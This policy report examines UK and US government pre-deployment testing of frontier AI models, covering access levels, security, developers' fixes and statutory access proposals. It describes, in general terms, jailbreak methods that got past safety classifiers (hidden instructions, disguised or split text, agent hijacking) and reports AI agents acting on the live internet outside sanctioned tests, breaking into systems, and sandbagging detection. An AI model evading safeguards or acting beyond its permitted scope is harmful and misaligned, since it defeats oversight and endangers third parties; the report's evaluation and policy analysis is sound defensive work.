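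The two institutes have learned most about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic told them how the safeguards work, what content they are meant to block and which weaknesses the companies already knew about. Testers who know this can attack the likely weak points without first spending days looking for them.

More information doesn't make up for shallow access to the model. Testers could read a complete description of Oak's training data and still not guess that two missing spaces would unlock the model, unless the developer had planted the trigger and admitted it. Testers often can't check what a developer tells them. A team with only five days would also have to choose between reading a long technical report and running tests.

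### Theft, leaks and remote testing

Deeper access increases what a dishonest or careless tester could steal or leak. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal details of its size and design. An attacker with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct some of the model's parameters. Testers who work with several companies may also accidentally pass on trade secrets.

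Fine-tuning a model on the developer's servers could also expose an institute's secrets. AISI would have to send its training examples there, and a government would not want a company to keep an expert's worked solution to a weapons problem.

Charnock and colleagues discuss several ways to reduce these risks, which differ in what they protect and how practical they are.

| Arrangement | How it protects the model | Drawbacks |
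|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | The parameters stay on the developer's servers | The developer may see the tests, and testers can use only the methods it supports |
| On-site testing | The developer controls who enters and what they take away | It takes up staff time on both sides |
| Secure computing | Special hardware or cryptography can hide the model from the testers and the tests from the developer | It is still inefficient for very large computations |

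A remote interface seems good enough for fine-tuning. Companies that already sell fine-tuning to customers would have trouble explaining why a government institute is a bigger risk, although an institute would need to train on dangerous examples that the commercial service might block. Charnock and colleagues think that developers could offer fine-tuning and most other grey-box access now without much added risk. Full white-box access is harder to protect remotely because testers would see much more of the model, so on-site testing is probably the best choice until secure computing becomes more efficient.

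The controls on testers' access are not yet very good. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, held three workshops with 39 experts from AI companies, government, civil society and cyber security. According to *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, an article in the trade publication Compare the Cloud, some evaluators may keep their access indefinitely because there is no standard way to withdraw it. A forgotten account could be very useful to a hostile state. RUSI's own summary, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, nevertheless recommends that security concerns not obstruct safety-critical evaluations. It also recommends that everyone use the same definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

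Developers may also doubt whether an institute can control the models it tests. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while several of its teams improved its security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It was ready to resume most testing only around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer could reasonably want to inspect those improvements before letting AISI run a fine-tuned copy of an unreleased model on the institute's own computers. Theft would be less of a worry if the copy stayed on the developer's servers, but the testers would still have to stop an agent from reaching the internet.

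## What the tests found and what developers changed

Even with deep access, a test makes a release safer only if the developer acts on the results. The institute has to find and report a weakness, the developer has to change the model or its safeguards, and someone has to check that the change works, preferably before launch. British ministers say much of this happens routinely. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. In April he said AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment", but he gave no examples on either occasion.

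The most detailed public evidence of what the institutes achieved comes from the companies they test, which chose what to disclose and had good reason to present the work as a success. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two institutes. AISI published only a short notice, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which referred readers to the companies' posts. NIST (2025) did the same for CAISI, crediting it with "concrete security improvements".

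### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI staff found two security flaws in the released version of ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and runs code on a user's behalf. The staff had learned how the system worked through early access. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

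CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws it had found in OpenAI's product, because the company's other protections would stop them. After more analysis, it combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This is the clearest public example of an institute's finding leading to a repair, but people were already using the product.

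AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied:

- prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse;
- helpful-only versions of its models;
- the written reasoning of its safety monitors, which are AI models that check conversations for danger;
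- the option to switch off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts.

AISI's staff looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a wide range of harmful requests. They also found settings that let harmful material pass in or out of the product without triggering any check. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's settings, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers further. The two teams met roughly once a week, and AISI attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them.

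OpenAI doesn't say how many of these repairs it made before each launch, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that red teams exposed seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI deployed fixes before release. AISI was one of several groups testing the product, so it may not have found all seven.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. The testers could attack an unprotected model first, then adapt their methods to versions with more protection.

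Government testers found that hidden instructions could mislead Anthropic's early classifiers, and that disguising harmful text or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces could get it past them. Anthropic patched the weakness to hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised text. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks, because it decided that blocking that single attack wasn't enough.

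Anthropic says the testers found weaknesses "both before and after deployment", but does not say how many they found in each period or how long the repairs took. When it published the account, Anthropic was still using a recent jailbreak to improve its safeguards, so at least one repair was unfinished.

### From finding to release

| Step | What the two accounts show |
|---|---|
| Access | Both companies describe in detail what they supplied |
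| Finding | Both describe the types of weakness in general terms |
| Report | OpenAI received more than a dozen from AISI; Anthropic gives no number |
| Change | Both list changes, but only the ChatGPT Agent repair has a time attached |
| Retest | OpenAI describes repeated rounds of testing; neither company gives results for each round |
| Release | Neither company mentions a launch that it delayed because of a finding |

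The record has the least information about retesting and release. Retesting is important because a repair may block only the exact attack that the testers reported, or may fail altogether. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 succeeded on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI provided for the test, but the configuration problem prevented retesting. A government could truthfully count this as a vulnerability found and acted on, even though no one at its institute knew whether the repair worked.

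Fixing a flaw does not show how many similar ones remain. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that after OpenAI fixed the flaws outsiders had found in ChatGPT Agent, it was unclear how hard the next one would be to find. The same doubt applied to GPT-5.6 a year later. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch and expected further testing to find similar ones, although OpenAI had dealt with the specific attacks reported.

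A finding that arrives a day after launch is still useful for a product like ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI can keep patching on its own servers, but nearly useless for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Months of access or a single test

Both companies concluded that working with the institutes over months achieved more than one-off tests. OpenAI wrote that ongoing work can "go deeper", and Anthropic wrote that it lets outside teams learn a system well enough to find more complex weaknesses.

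The details mostly support them. If CAISI's team had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported two apparently harmless flaws. AISI could try its attacks on safeguards that OpenAI had just changed, which it couldn't have done if it had left after a week. The institutes also built an automated system that gradually improved a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers into an effective universal one. Such a tool takes time to build, but testers can reuse it on the next version.

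It is harder to say how much of the benefit came from time alone, because the companies also gave the testers unusually deep access, including the monitors' reasoning and the classifiers' scores. A short test with the same access might have found many of the same flaws, but nobody ran that comparison. Either way, AISI's summer of work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 would add at most two to a count of models tested.

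### Counting vulnerabilities

An institute could be judged by the number of vulnerabilities it finds instead of the number of models it tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites as evidence of AISI's effectiveness that it has "identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations". The paper links this claim to the annual report of AISI's parent department, DSIT, but the report's performance section, which describes AISI's work, gives no number of vulnerabilities.

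The figure more likely comes from AISI's director, Beaumont, who wrote in December 2025 that biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". He didn't say that AISI found them all before deployment, and the companies' accounts show that testing continued after launch. Over about a year, his statement seems to have turned into a claim that dozens were found before release, which overstates the evidence for early access.

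The published counts also use different units. VentureBeat's seven were universal exploits in one product, OpenAI's "more than a dozen" were reports, and Beaumont's "dozens" covered work with two companies. Beaumont also cited 62,000 vulnerabilities from the exercise with Grey Swan. If that exercise involved 1.8 million attempts, as Raconteur reported, the total equals about 3.4% of them and probably counts successful attempts rather than separate flaws. Twice as many attempts at the same success rate would have raised the total to 124,000, even though the models were no less safe.

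A rising count can mean several things:

- **The safeguards got worse.** A careless developer gives testers more to find.
- **The testing got better.** AISI found some flaws in OpenAI's safeguards with tools and information that a real attacker wouldn't have. Fixing those flaws is worthwhile, but it probably reduces the danger by less than fixing a flaw that any customer could find.
- **The testers divided the flaws more finely.** If a filter misses harmful text in any of 20 simple codes, they could report one flaw or 20.

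The count also doesn't measure how much each finding matters. The single jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards may have mattered more than a dozen findings that led to small patches. And if an institute's advice works, its testers should eventually find fewer flaws.

A developer could learn more by having two teams test separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by checking how many animals they catch twice. If the teams find *a* and *b* flaws, and *m* flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

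total ≈ (*a* × *b*) ÷ *m*

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10. If six flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20, and the teams have found 16 of them. If only one appears on both, the estimated total is 120, and they have found 21. The number found differs by only five between the two cases, but the estimated number still undiscovered rises from four to 99.

These estimates of how many flaws remain are rough and could be too low, because some flaws are much easier to find than others and both teams will tend to find the easy ones. The method also fails if the teams share their discoveries, so it would not suit AISI and CAISI when they work together.

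### The fortyfold difference

The AI Security Institute's best-known evidence of progress is a comparison of how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The older system took 10 minutes and the newer one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

AISI has broken into every system it has tested, so a minister learns almost nothing new from another success. Knowing that the break-in took seven hours is more useful, especially since AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

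The comparison covers only two systems, and AISI doesn't name them or say whether one company made both. The 10-minute attack relied on a weakness that was already public, while the longer one required the expert to invent something new. Fixing the known weakness in the older system might have removed much of the difference. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) summarised the result as testers taking 40 times longer than two years earlier, which presents a comparison of two systems as a general trend.

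The result doesn't show who caused the improvement. In data from a public attack competition, models' capability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection at several companies and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. The institutes helped with some of that work, but so did many others. OpenAI alone reported more than 5,000 hours of internal and external testing of its biological safeguards. According to its *ChatGPT agent* system card, the company had also decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as a high biological risk and activate stronger safeguards without definitive evidence that the product was dangerous.

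Differences between companies also count against the idea that access leads to safety. Among the recent systems AISI tested, it could break some with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort developers put into them, and on which systems they chose to protect. Companies that want to improve their safeguards can use test results to decide where to focus, but testing can't make a company do that work.

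Better evidence of AISI's own contribution would be how long it took to attack the same system before and after the developer acted on AISI's findings. The closest published example is AISI's judgment, reported by OpenAI, that the company's safeguards became substantially stronger during their work together in 2025. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. This is encouraging, but AISI was judging work it had taken part in, and neither organisation published how long the attacks took.

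### Tests that find nothing

Careful tests with reassuring results matter a great deal for some risks, but an institute would get no credit for them if governments judged it by the flaws it found. By December 2025, AISI had found no model that deliberately underperformed in its tests without instructions to do so, and no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. Both findings help a government decide which risks to prioritize.

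Their value depends on how likely the test was to detect the problem. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and the test never reports an ability that isn't there. If the test would detect the ability with probability *s*, the chance that the model has it despite a clean result is:

0.2 × (1 − *s*) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − *s*) + 0.8]

| Chance that the test detects the ability | Chance that the model has it after a clean result |
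|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 17% |

The government should change its plans after a clean result from the best test, but officials learn almost nothing from a clean result on the worst one.

Testers can estimate *s* by trying their methods on models known to have the problem. AISI did this by instructing models to underperform. Probes worked well on small models for both easy and hard tasks, but both probes and monitors that read the model's output were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with tools. AISI's failure to find spontaneous sandbagging is therefore moderately reassuring, and will become less so if models improve faster than the detectors.

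### Findings for governments

Some findings are useful even if the developer changes nothing. AISI found that the odds of people without a scientific background writing a workable plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with the internet alone. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the group with the model would have. A government could use such a result to decide how urgently to tighten controls on laboratory supplies.

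AISI expects strong safeguards on the leading models to delay misuse, not prevent it forever, because building a model with the same abilities gets cheaper each year. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of an ability and when criminals can use it. Early access can lengthen this buffer by giving officials more notice.

Some evidence suggests that the information reaches government departments. Beaumont says AISI ran several exercises and briefings in 2025 with national security partners and other parts of government, and Narayan says AISI shares findings with departments to help protect critical infrastructure. Little is known about what the departments did with those findings. DSIT's annual report lists failure to spot important technologies as one of the department's main risks, but doesn't include AISI's tests among the measures taken in response.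 That list covers risks to DSIT's own goals, so AISI may well have influenced decisions elsewhere, many of them secret.

### Delayed and altered launches

There appears to be no public case of a developer delaying or cancelling a launch because of an institute's finding. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 comes closest, but the US government had asked for the restriction, and its request may have been unrelated to the jailbreaks AISI found.

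The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the institutes have never delayed a launch. Companies seldom publish their planned launch dates, so nobody outside a company would notice if it delayed a launch by a week to fix a problem. CAISI has also evaluated unreleased models, and a developer may have held one back because of what CAISI found, or may not have finished building it.

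## Who decides whether an institute gets access

An institute can find flaws only in the models that developers agree to share. In September 2026 it became clear that the developers' own government may also influence which models they share. AISI missed pre-deployment access to at least one major American model that month, although its staff were presumably as skilled as in the summer.

### Goodwill before 2026

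By the spring of 2024, Politico was reporting that AISI could not get some developers' models despite the Bletchley agreement. A House of Commons committee raised concerns about those reports, according to Computer Weekly. In the same month, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group that studies data and AI, called in *Safety first?* for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach.

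Access then improved without a new law. In 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have worked with every frontier company before deployment. On 16 June another minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Westminster Brief reports both statements.

Ministers also used this access as a reason not to rush legislation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that a law might eventually be part of the government's approach, but that AISI already received recent frontier models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic launched a major model that AISI had not seen.

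### Forty days in autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the model has relaxed safeguards, so it would have been especially useful to test. The Financial Times reported the following week that AISI had not received it, although comparable American organisations had.

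Meanwhile, OpenAI had given AISI access to GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September. When ITPro asked about Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson cited AISI's test of Astra as evidence that the institute was still working closely with industry.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave another reason, "Because they're American companies".

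The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. In a speech the next day, Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Much of this account rests on people whom reporters did not name.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI acknowledged it in a published letter |
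| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office and AISI's director both confirmed it |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models | Unnamed sources told Politico, and an unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
| The request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | LBC reported this as fact, but neither government nor Anthropic has confirmed it |
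| The White House reversed its decision | The Telegraph reported it; the minister spoke only of work to "retain" access |
| AISI tested Gemini 4 Argon | The minister confirmed it |

A letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, quoted in The Tribune, confirms that AISI did not get access to the model but does not explain why. Stan reports that Anthropic's announcement described the model as available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government on expanding access. That suggests the government was involved, but Anthropic may have proposed the limit itself.

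LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* goes further and states that the White House request led Anthropic to withhold the model. This is uncertain because Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the launch, and nobody has published when the White House made it. The senior official described the request as the policy for "every new frontier model", which would include both Mythos 5.1 and Astra, yet AISI received Astra. US agencies may have already finished testing Astra, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official claimed.

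No report suggests that Anthropic withheld access because of the July incident, in which agents using Mythos 5 acted on the live internet during AISI's tests. This is possible, and the loss of access would then reflect badly on AISI, but Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, and OpenAI continued to share models even though one of its own had been involved in the same tests.

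The length of the interruption is also hard to establish. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it at 17 days, the time between Politico's report of the request on 24 September and the Telegraph's report of the reversal. The White House could have made its request well before Politico reported it. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September gives 40 days, but AISI had models for some of that time. It would normally have received Mythos 5.1 before the release, and it may never have received it at all.

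Neither AISI nor the developers appear to have said whether AISI later tested Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol. Kelly reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, apparently meaning Opus 5.5, but he cited the White House request as evidence, not any statement about that model. Narayan's speech doesn't settle the matter either, because the only model he named came from Google, while the reported request had named OpenAI and Anthropic.

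In December, AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a pre-release version. This is better evidence that OpenAI's cooperation continued. There is no comparable public evidence that Anthropic's did.

### What an annual count would have shown

An exact annual count would have been more useful than the government's running total, but it would probably have hidden the episode too. Suppose an institute normally tests 12 models a year before release, and developers spread their launches evenly. A complete loss of access for 40 days would cost it:

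12 × 40 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.3 models

The number of launches could easily vary by more than one from year to year. If launches came at random and averaged 12 a year, the standard deviation would be about 3.5, the square root of 12. A fall from 12 to 11 would therefore give a reader no reason to suspect that a foreign government had intervened.

The coverage rate would be more sensitive, but only if AISI disclosed which models it had not tested. Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least six models between 1 and 22 September: Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI tested Astra before release and did not test Mythos 5.1. The public record doesn't show whether it tested the other four before release, so its coverage of the six could be anywhere from 17% (one model) to 83% (five).

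Even an exact rate would not have shown how well AISI did its job. The institute could test models about as well on 1 September as in June, when ministers were celebrating its access to Mythos and Fable. It lost access to the next version because of a decision by Anthropic, the US government or both.

Access can also depend on policies that have nothing to do with testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes an American lawyer, Preston Byrne, who suggested Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. Byrne had no known role in the decision, but if the White House took the same view, a dispute about online speech could lower AISI's coverage rate.

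### Is winning access part of the job?

There is a good case for holding an institute responsible for its access even though developers make the decision, since they are more likely to share models with an institute that is discreet and competent. A diplomatic service's record similarly includes negotiations that failed because the other side refused. Access rose between 2024 and the summer of 2026 without a law requiring it, which is probably a real achievement.

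The events of October partly support this view. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, cites the Telegraph's account that Narayan lobbied for the reversal. Narayan said that a gathering of AI executives with King Charles III helped bring it about. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was also promoting AISI at the United Nations the week the request became public. AISI's reputation presumably helped them. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has said that the institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI.

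But ministers made most of these efforts, with help from a king. If access measures performance here, it measures the British government's diplomacy at least as much as its testers' skill. Parliament could reasonably ask the AI minister to explain why a developer refused access to a model, and judge AISI on what it did with the models it received. AISI would deserve more of the blame if a developer withdrew because of a leak, or if a company stopped giving it access but continued to work with similar foreign institutes.

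Whoever is to blame, a loss of access shows a government that it may have to prepare for an attack by a model its experts have never examined, and that its plans rely too heavily on foreign cooperation. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, drew the second conclusion, calling any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web.

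That seems too pessimistic after the reversal, but the new arrangement could be fragile. The US government lifted its June export controls within three weeks, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the abrupt change as part of a volatile approach. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the October arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

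Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on privileged access. It could do more to support British companies that test AI and develop research in areas such as verifying and tracing what agents do. Several other national institutes already use its open-source testing software, Inspect. This work could continue even if every American company stopped sharing models, but a count of models tested would not reflect it.

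Most other governments would score poorly on such a count even if their testers were good. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have set up institutes like AISI, but few appear to have regular access to unreleased frontier models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, three months after its launch and after months of talks. ENISA still did not have Mythos 5.1. A low number for a European or Asian institute mostly reflects where the developers are based and whom they choose to work with.

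### What happens when access becomes the target

A government that judges its institute by access gives it a reason to avoid upsetting developers. Suppose a company supplies four models a year, and a harsh public report creates a 10% chance that it will withdraw access for a year. Publishing the report would lose the institute 0.4 models on average (4 × 0.1) and add none, so a director who cared only about the number of models would never publish it.

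There is no public evidence that AISI has softened its criticism for this reason, and there is some evidence that it hasn't. In August it reported that agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had acted outside its tests. On 28 September, four days after Politico reported the White House request, it published its findings on unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra, though it could have delayed them to please OpenAI. The British government was more cautious and did not criticise Anthropic directly over Mythos 5.1, as The Next Web observed. Outsiders can't see which reports AISI decided not to publish, or how it chose the wording of the ones it published.

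An institute judged by how many models it tests before deployment may also accept tests that are too short or too late to be much use. Insisting on a longer test cannot raise its count, and would lower it if the developer refused. A few days with an important model are still better than none. AISI's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was short and its test of Gemini 4 Argon may have come late, but nobody has shown that AISI accepted these terms to increase its count.

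The White House's reported policy could have made late testing more common even without an outright refusal. If US agencies used all 30 days that President Trump's June order allows and the developer then launched immediately, AISI would receive the model on launch day but could still add it to its total. Joint testing, which the British and American institutes have done before, would avoid this delay, but a government that wants to secure its own systems first may not agree to it.

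A more speculative risk is that institutes will prefer cooperative developers. An institute could spend months persuading a reluctant company to share one model, or use the time to test several from companies that already want its help. Testing several produces a higher count, even though the reluctant company may have the weakest safeguards. AISI's published work concentrates on OpenAI and Anthropic, but they also make many of the most capable models, so this doesn't show that AISI chose the easier partners. Ministers have refused to discuss whether AISI tested Grok, which makes the question harder to answer.

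Developers also gain from cooperation, because AISI provides expert testing they might otherwise have to buy. That gives AISI some bargaining power, but it would have more if it could turn down a poor offer without appearing to have failed.

### Compulsory access in the European Union

A law could make access less dependent on goodwill. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate general-purpose AI models. It can do so when a developer's documents don't contain enough information to check whether the developer is following the Act, or to investigate serious risks across the EU from the most powerful models. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access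 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 so far. ENISA, a separate agency without the Commission's power to compel access, tested Mythos 5 after negotiations with Anthropic. The threat of compulsion may have helped the negotiations, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The Act would probably not have given Europe early access to Mythos 5.1 either. It applies to general-purpose models placed on the EU market, and Anthropic had limited this one to American organisations. Article 92 also doesn't provide for routine testing before every launch. The Commission needs a reason connected with compliance or serious risk to evaluate a model, so Europeans may often already be using the model by then.

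Compulsory access changes what a coverage rate measures, and the change depends on how the law works.

| Rule | What a high rate suggests | What a low rate could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Developers volunteer their models | Developers and their governments are cooperative | Companies refused, or the institute didn't ask |
| Developers must submit every frontier model | Companies obey the law and testers can keep up | Companies broke the law, or there are too few testers |
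| An authority may demand a model when it has cause | The authority uses its power often | Developers gave it little cause for concern, or it was too timid |

The EU's system is closest to the one in the last row. If the Commission evaluated no models in a year, it may have found all the answers it needed in the developers' documents, or the AI Office may have lacked the staff or political support to act. If the law required every model to be tested, the public would expect nothing less than a rate of 100%, and that rate would no longer show that companies trusted the testers.

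A legal duty might also increase the number of tests without making them more useful. The law can require a company to supply a model, and perhaps a version without safeguards, but it would be much harder to require the weekly meetings and frank explanations that helped AISI find flaws in OpenAI's products. A company that resented the test could follow the rules exactly and volunteer nothing more. This risk is plausible, but the EU has too little experience with its power for anyone to know how large it is.

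### Proposals to make testing mandatory

Calls for compulsory testing in Britain had grown before the White House intervened. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In a letter to a different committee on 23 September, the day before Politico published its report, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

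On 13 October, the day after his speech, MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with AISI. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety. It listed the lack of statutory access as one of ten gaps in Britain's protections.

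MPs on the committee want a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks and delay or prohibit a launch, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. AISI would provide technical evidence. This division would help AISI's testers keep a good relationship with a company's engineers, because the regulator would deal with refusals and penalties. It would also weaken the case for judging AISI by its access, since the regulator would be responsible for securing that access.

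A British law could secure access more easily when a company is reluctant than when the White House is hostile. The June export controls applied to all foreign nationals, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. If Britain demanded access to a model under such controls, the company could not obey both governments. Britain could keep the model off its market, which would protect the public from some misuse, but AISI would still be unable to test it. The committee therefore wants ministers to include model access in their plans for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that he wanted an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

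California may have more power over developers because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. Governor Gavin Newsom published proposals in November for mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). State law already provides for private organisations to do this kind of testing, so the proposals might not help AISI or CAISI get access. President Trump, who signed an order in December 2025 to curb state regulation of AI, could also oppose the proposals.

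Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee has since suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. If Australia adopted that idea, American companies would have a new commercial reason to let AISI test their models, and AISI's count could rise because of an Australian law.

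## Grading access instead of counting it

An Australian law might bring AISI more models without giving its testers more time with any of them or a better version to test. To find out whether access is improving, a government would have to grade the access its testers get in each test. Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale for this in January 2026, and several other groups have published standards that partly overlap with it.

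### Three levels of access

Each level on the scale specifies how deeply testers can examine the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. A developer reaches a level only if it also provides everything the lower levels require.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, and a choice of classifiers on or off | Standing instructions and tools, broad topics in the training data, brief statements about the developer's own results, how the safeguards work | At least 20 working days |
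| 2 | Fine-tuning on the testers' own data, token probabilities, classifier responses, control over how the model picks each token | Settings used in the released product, a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
| 3 | All internal values, custom training methods, full access to the classifiers | Detailed contents of the training data, full test reports with transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 working days |

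Charnock and colleagues suggest level 1 access for minor updates and low-risk models, and level 2 for significantly more capable models. Level 3 might suit the largest advances, or cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results. They think companies could provide level 2 access now.

The time requirements are the least convincing part of the scale. Levels 1 and 2 both have a 20-day minimum, although the paper describes level 2 as giving testers longer. It also says level 1 testers have too little time to design their own tests, although 20 days are supposed to be enough for that. It reports in one place that some evaluations have exceeded 20 working days, and in another that no company appears to have given outsiders more than 20. A government that adopted the scale would first need to resolve these inconsistencies, probably by setting a longer minimum for level 2.

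### The European standards behind the levels

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and recognises three standards developers could use to meet that requirement. Charnock and colleagues match each standard to one of their levels.

| Standard in the Code | Meaning | Level | Main evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | What developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks | 1 | Companies already let outsiders prompt models before release, and the Code supports the other requirements |
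| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | 2 | Companies have offered fine-tuning and token probabilities, and have shown the institutes their classifiers' scores |
| More innovative | Techniques more advanced than the state of the art | 3 | White-box methods have worked on open models, but no outside evaluator is known to have used them on a closed one |

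The Code contains no access levels, so the matches are the researchers' interpretation, and some are stronger than others. The 20 days come directly from the Code. The match for a version with few safeguards is weaker, because the Code sets out that requirement for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that it should apply before release too, since supplying such a version carries similar costs and security risks at either time. Their argument seems reasonable, but a developer could dispute it.

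The evidence for level 2 is weaker. For fine-tuning and token probabilities, Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI pages from 2023 that appear to describe features for ordinary customers. Selling fine-tuning on a finished product shows that it is technically possible, but not that the company would let a government fine-tune an unreleased model on examples about weapons.

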